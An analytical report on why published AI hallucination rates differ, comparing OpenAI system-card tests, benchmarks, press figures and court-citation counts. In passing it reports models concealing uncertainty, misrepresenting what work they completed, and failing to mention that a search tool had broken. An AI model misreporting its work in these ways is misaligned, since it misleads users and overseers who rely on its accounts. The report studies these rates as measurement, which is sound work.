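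GPT-5 Thinking appears in both tests. Its share of wrong claims fell from 4.5% in the first to 1.1% in the second, but its share of answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. An improvement in the model would normally lower both rates, so it is more likely that OpenAI changed the prompts, the grader or the way it divides answers into claims. The 5.8% for GPT-5.2 is therefore not evidence that it was less reliable than GPT-5 had been at launch. GPT-5.2 did better in the test that included both models.

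OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a sample even closer to ordinary use. For the simulation mentioned in the previous section, OpenAI drew conversations uniformly at random from those of ChatGPT users who let it use their data to improve its models, excluding conversations with media such as images. From the results, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model at the time, would conceal its uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent what work it had completed about 30% less often.

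The simulation also looked for fabricated facts. OpenAI calls their overall rate "very low" and notes that the automated judge is less precise for this category, meaning more of its flags are wrong. But the test was for misaligned behavior, and the judge relied on the model's written reasoning. It could easily miss a falsehood when nothing in that reasoning casts doubt on it, which is the more ordinary kind of hallucination. The rate of factual error could therefore be much higher than the rate of fabricated facts.

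### Prompts chosen because models fail on them

In August 2026, OpenAI compared new versions of GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they replaced in ChatGPT. It used three sets of prompts. The first represents fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, the second consists of user-flagged conversations like those described in the previous section, and the third consists of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI's warning that error rates on such prompts don't reflect those in production applies to all three sets.

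GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's error rate was more than 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions but only about 30% lower on the other two sets. So even the relative improvement from one model to another can depend on the queries.

For conversations that users flagged, OpenAI reports whether the new model makes any factual error and whether it repeats the error the user reported. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, but it repeated the reported ones significantly less often. A model can avoid a known mistake and make a different one in the same answer, so counting only repeated errors would have exaggerated the improvement. In September, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding factual errors overall and significantly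 better at avoiding the reported ones. The gains were clearest when the models had little time to reason.

Crónica Viva's *OpenAI presenta GPT-6.1 Terra, con mejor comprensión visual y menos errores factuales* (2026) reported a larger drop in October, from an error rate of 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 16.7% for its successor, GPT-6.1 Terra, on an internal OpenAI test with low reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* also presents the new model as significantly more factually accurate.

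The test probably used conversations that users had flagged, since a test on such conversations is the only hallucination test listed in the table of contents of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. An error rate above 50% is also much more likely on a collection of past failures than on ordinary traffic.

A drop of this size on hard prompts can have a small effect on the average user. Suppose that prompts like these make up 1% of traffic and that both models are wrong on 2% of the rest. The older model's overall error rate would be

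0.01 × 53.6% + 0.99 × 2% ≈ 2.5%,

and the newer one's would be about 2.1%. Errors on the hard prompts would fall by 69%, but errors overall by only about 15%. The effect would be larger if the newer model also did better on easy prompts, which the test doesn't measure.

### Hard factual questions, with and without web search

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, consists of difficult factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on version 1.1, dated November 7, 2026. This was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, a condition that excludes models that decline nearly everything.

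When Artificial Analysis introduced the benchmark in 2025, it defined the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not among all questions. In the previous section's example, this measure more than tripled although the model had only improved. If version 1.1 uses the same definition, the 4.2% means that Gemini 4 Carbon was wrong on at most 4.2% of the 55% of questions it didn't answer correctly, or about 2.3% of the total. For each wrong answer, there would be about 23 questions that it declined or answered only in part. Voss also cites an October 2026 comparison of AI platforms by First Page Sage, in which the platforms that declined more often hallucinated less overall.

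Web search doesn't necessarily reduce a model's error rate to a few percent. In *AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎*, a Taiwanese article about whether hallucination has really been solved, 張 (2026) cites a February 2026 study in which the best model had an average hallucination rate of 30.2% with web search. 張 doesn't name the study, describe its questions or say what the 30.2% is a percentage of. The rate is about six times the 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking on ChatGPT prompts half a year earlier, also with browsing. The best models probably didn't become less reliable in those six months, so the difference most likely comes from harder questions or a stricter definition of error.

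The same article cites research at Stanford University that found hallucination rates of 58% to 88% for general-purpose models on legal queries. It gives rates of 17% to 34% for specialized legal tools. Developers have since replaced the models tested in those studies.

Some tests are much easier because they give models all the facts they need. Vectara, a company that sells search software, maintains a leaderboard that tests models on summarizing short documents. Voss gives error rates from July 2026 of 7% for GPT-5.4 and 3.3% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

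### Why invented court citations don't give a rate

Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, the court ordered two attorneys to pay more than $110,000 over briefs that cited 15 nonexistent cases and included eight invented quotations.

These cases show that models make such errors on requests people really send, and that lawyers miss some of the errors. The diagonal argument can't establish either point. But the cases don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings lawyers prepare with AI. The tracker added about 1,400 cases in a year. If lawyers prepared 100,000 filings with AI in that time, 1.4% of them led to a known case, but if they prepared ten million, only 0.014% did.

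For the same reason, the rapid increase doesn't show that models are getting worse. If the number of AI-assisted filings grew tenfold in a year while the share with an invented citation fell by half, the number of cases would still grow fivefold. Opposing lawyers and judges may also be checking citations more carefully, which would raise the count without any change in the filings.

Even a perfect count of court filings with invented citations wouldn't measure how often models invent them. Lawyers who check every citation remove the false ones before filing, so the count depends on how carefully lawyers check as well as how reliable the models are. A filing also counts once whether it contains one invented citation or many.

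Other figures from the press don't show how often models hallucinate in ordinary use. 張 reports that GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, checked 45 citations in a KPMG report on AI agents and found that only five pointed correctly to their source. That failure rate is very high, but the report made the news because of it. 張 also cites an analysis by ChatSee.ai of more than 10,000 failures of AI systems in companies, in which hallucination accounted for less than 10%. Because this is a share of failures rather than of answers, it would fall if other kinds of failure became more common, even if models hallucinated as often as before.

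### The measured rates side by side

The table's rows run roughly from the queries closest to ordinary use to those furthest from it. Where a row lists several models, their rates are in the same order.

| Queries and date | Models | What the rate counts | Rate | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real conversations, April–August 2023 | 25 models, mostly small and open | Answers with a hallucination, out of 800 | 31.4% | Ren and colleagues |
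| The same | The same | Conversations with a hallucination, out of 400 | 40.8% | Ren and colleagues |
| Prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic, with browsing, August 2025 | GPT-4o, o3, gpt-5-main, gpt-5-thinking | Answers with a major error | 20.6%, 22.0%, 11.6%, 4.8% | OpenAI |
| The same | The same | Wrong claims, out of all claims | 12.9%, 12.7%, 9.6%, 4.5% | OpenAI |
| Prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations, from the GPT-5.2 system card | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 Thinking | Answers with a major error | 7.3%, 8.8%, 5.8% | Aigazine |
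| The same | The same | Wrong claims, out of all claims | 1.1%, 1.5%, 0.8% | Aigazine |
| Summaries of supplied documents, July 2026 | GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summaries with a hallucination | 7%, 3.3% | Voss |
| Internal OpenAI test, probably on conversations that users flagged, October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-6.1 Terra | Factual errors, denominator not stated | 53.6%, 16.7% | Crónica Viva |
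| AA-Omniscience v1.1, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly (2025 definition) | 4.2% | Voss |
| Unnamed study with web search, February 2026 | The best model tested | Not stated | 30.2% | 張 |

The last figures in each row can't be compared across the three models, because the models answered different queries and the rates have different denominators. They therefore don't show that Gemini 4 Carbon is slightly more reliable than gpt-5-thinking or far more reliable than GPT-6.1 Terra.

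### How much depends on the queries, the model and the tools

None of these tests varies the queries, the model and the tools separately, so it isn't possible to tell exactly how much each contributes to the differences. But some pairs of figures keep one of the three fixed, which gives a rough idea of how much each can matter.

On the same queries, one model's error rate can be several times another's. On the August 2025 prompts, o3 made a major error in 4.6 times as many answers as gpt-5-thinking did. GPT-5.6 Terra's error rate was 3.2 times that of GPT-6.1 Terra, and GPT-5.5 Instant's was about 2.5 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

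Changing the queries while keeping the same model can have at least as large an effect. As described earlier, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of SimpleQA's questions wrongly, while 4.8% of its answers to ChatGPT prompts had a major error. Not all of this difference comes from the questions, because the ChatGPT test allowed browsing and the 4.8% excludes minor errors, while SimpleQA usually tests what models know without searching.

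Gemini 2.5 Flash hallucinated in 3.3% of its summaries in Vectara's test and in about 16% of its answers to the Korean financial questions from the previous section, not counting unnecessary refusals. It had the relevant documents in both tests. The second rate is about five times the first, but the tests used different graders and definitions of hallucination as well as different tasks.

The measurement method can matter nearly as much. GPT-5 Thinking's share of wrong claims differed by a factor of four between two OpenAI tests, both meant to resemble ChatGPT traffic. On AuthenHallu, the choice of grader alone could have changed the reported rate by a factor of three.

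The effect of tools is the hardest to isolate. Specialized legal tools had much lower error rates than general-purpose models in the older legal studies, but the tools may also have used different models and faced different questions. The effect of losing a tool also depends on the model. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool wasn't working. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

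A twofold or threefold difference between published error rates is weak evidence about which model is better, unless the models answered the same queries and the same grader assessed their answers.

### Whether error rates have fallen

Error rates on comparable prompts have fallen considerably since 2025, though not with every new model. The share of answers with a major error was 78% lower for GPT-5 Thinking than for o3. Compared with GPT-5 Thinking, it was about a fifth higher for GPT-5.1 Thinking and about a fifth lower for GPT-5.2 Thinking. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on prompts representative of fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations.

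For the other two prompt sets, Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a collection of sourced claims, also records OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.5 Instant with its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant. The newer model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on medical, legal and financial prompts and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged. If the later 60% reduction applies on top of these, GPT-5.6 Sol makes about 81% fewer errors than GPT-5.3 Instant on the first set and about 75% fewer on the second.

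This calculation is approximate. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June 2026, so the August comparison may have used a later version than the earlier tests did. OpenAI may also have changed the prompts or the grader, as it seems to have done between its tests of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

Such a calculation shouldn't be extended back to 2023 by comparing AuthenHallu's 31.4% with the 5.8% for GPT-5.2, because AuthenHallu counts answers that don't fit the request as well as false ones, and its users were talking to small models without web search. The article by 張 says that the overall hallucination rate of language models has fallen from 38% to 8.2% since 2021, but it doesn't say which queries either figure covers. ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021, so the decline can't describe what its users experienced.

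Comparisons on fixed prompts may also overstate how much the error rate has fallen for users. People who find that a chatbot handles simple questions well may start giving it harder tasks, such as reviewing a contract instead of defining a word. The model could then improve on every type of query while the share of wrong answers that people receive hardly changes.
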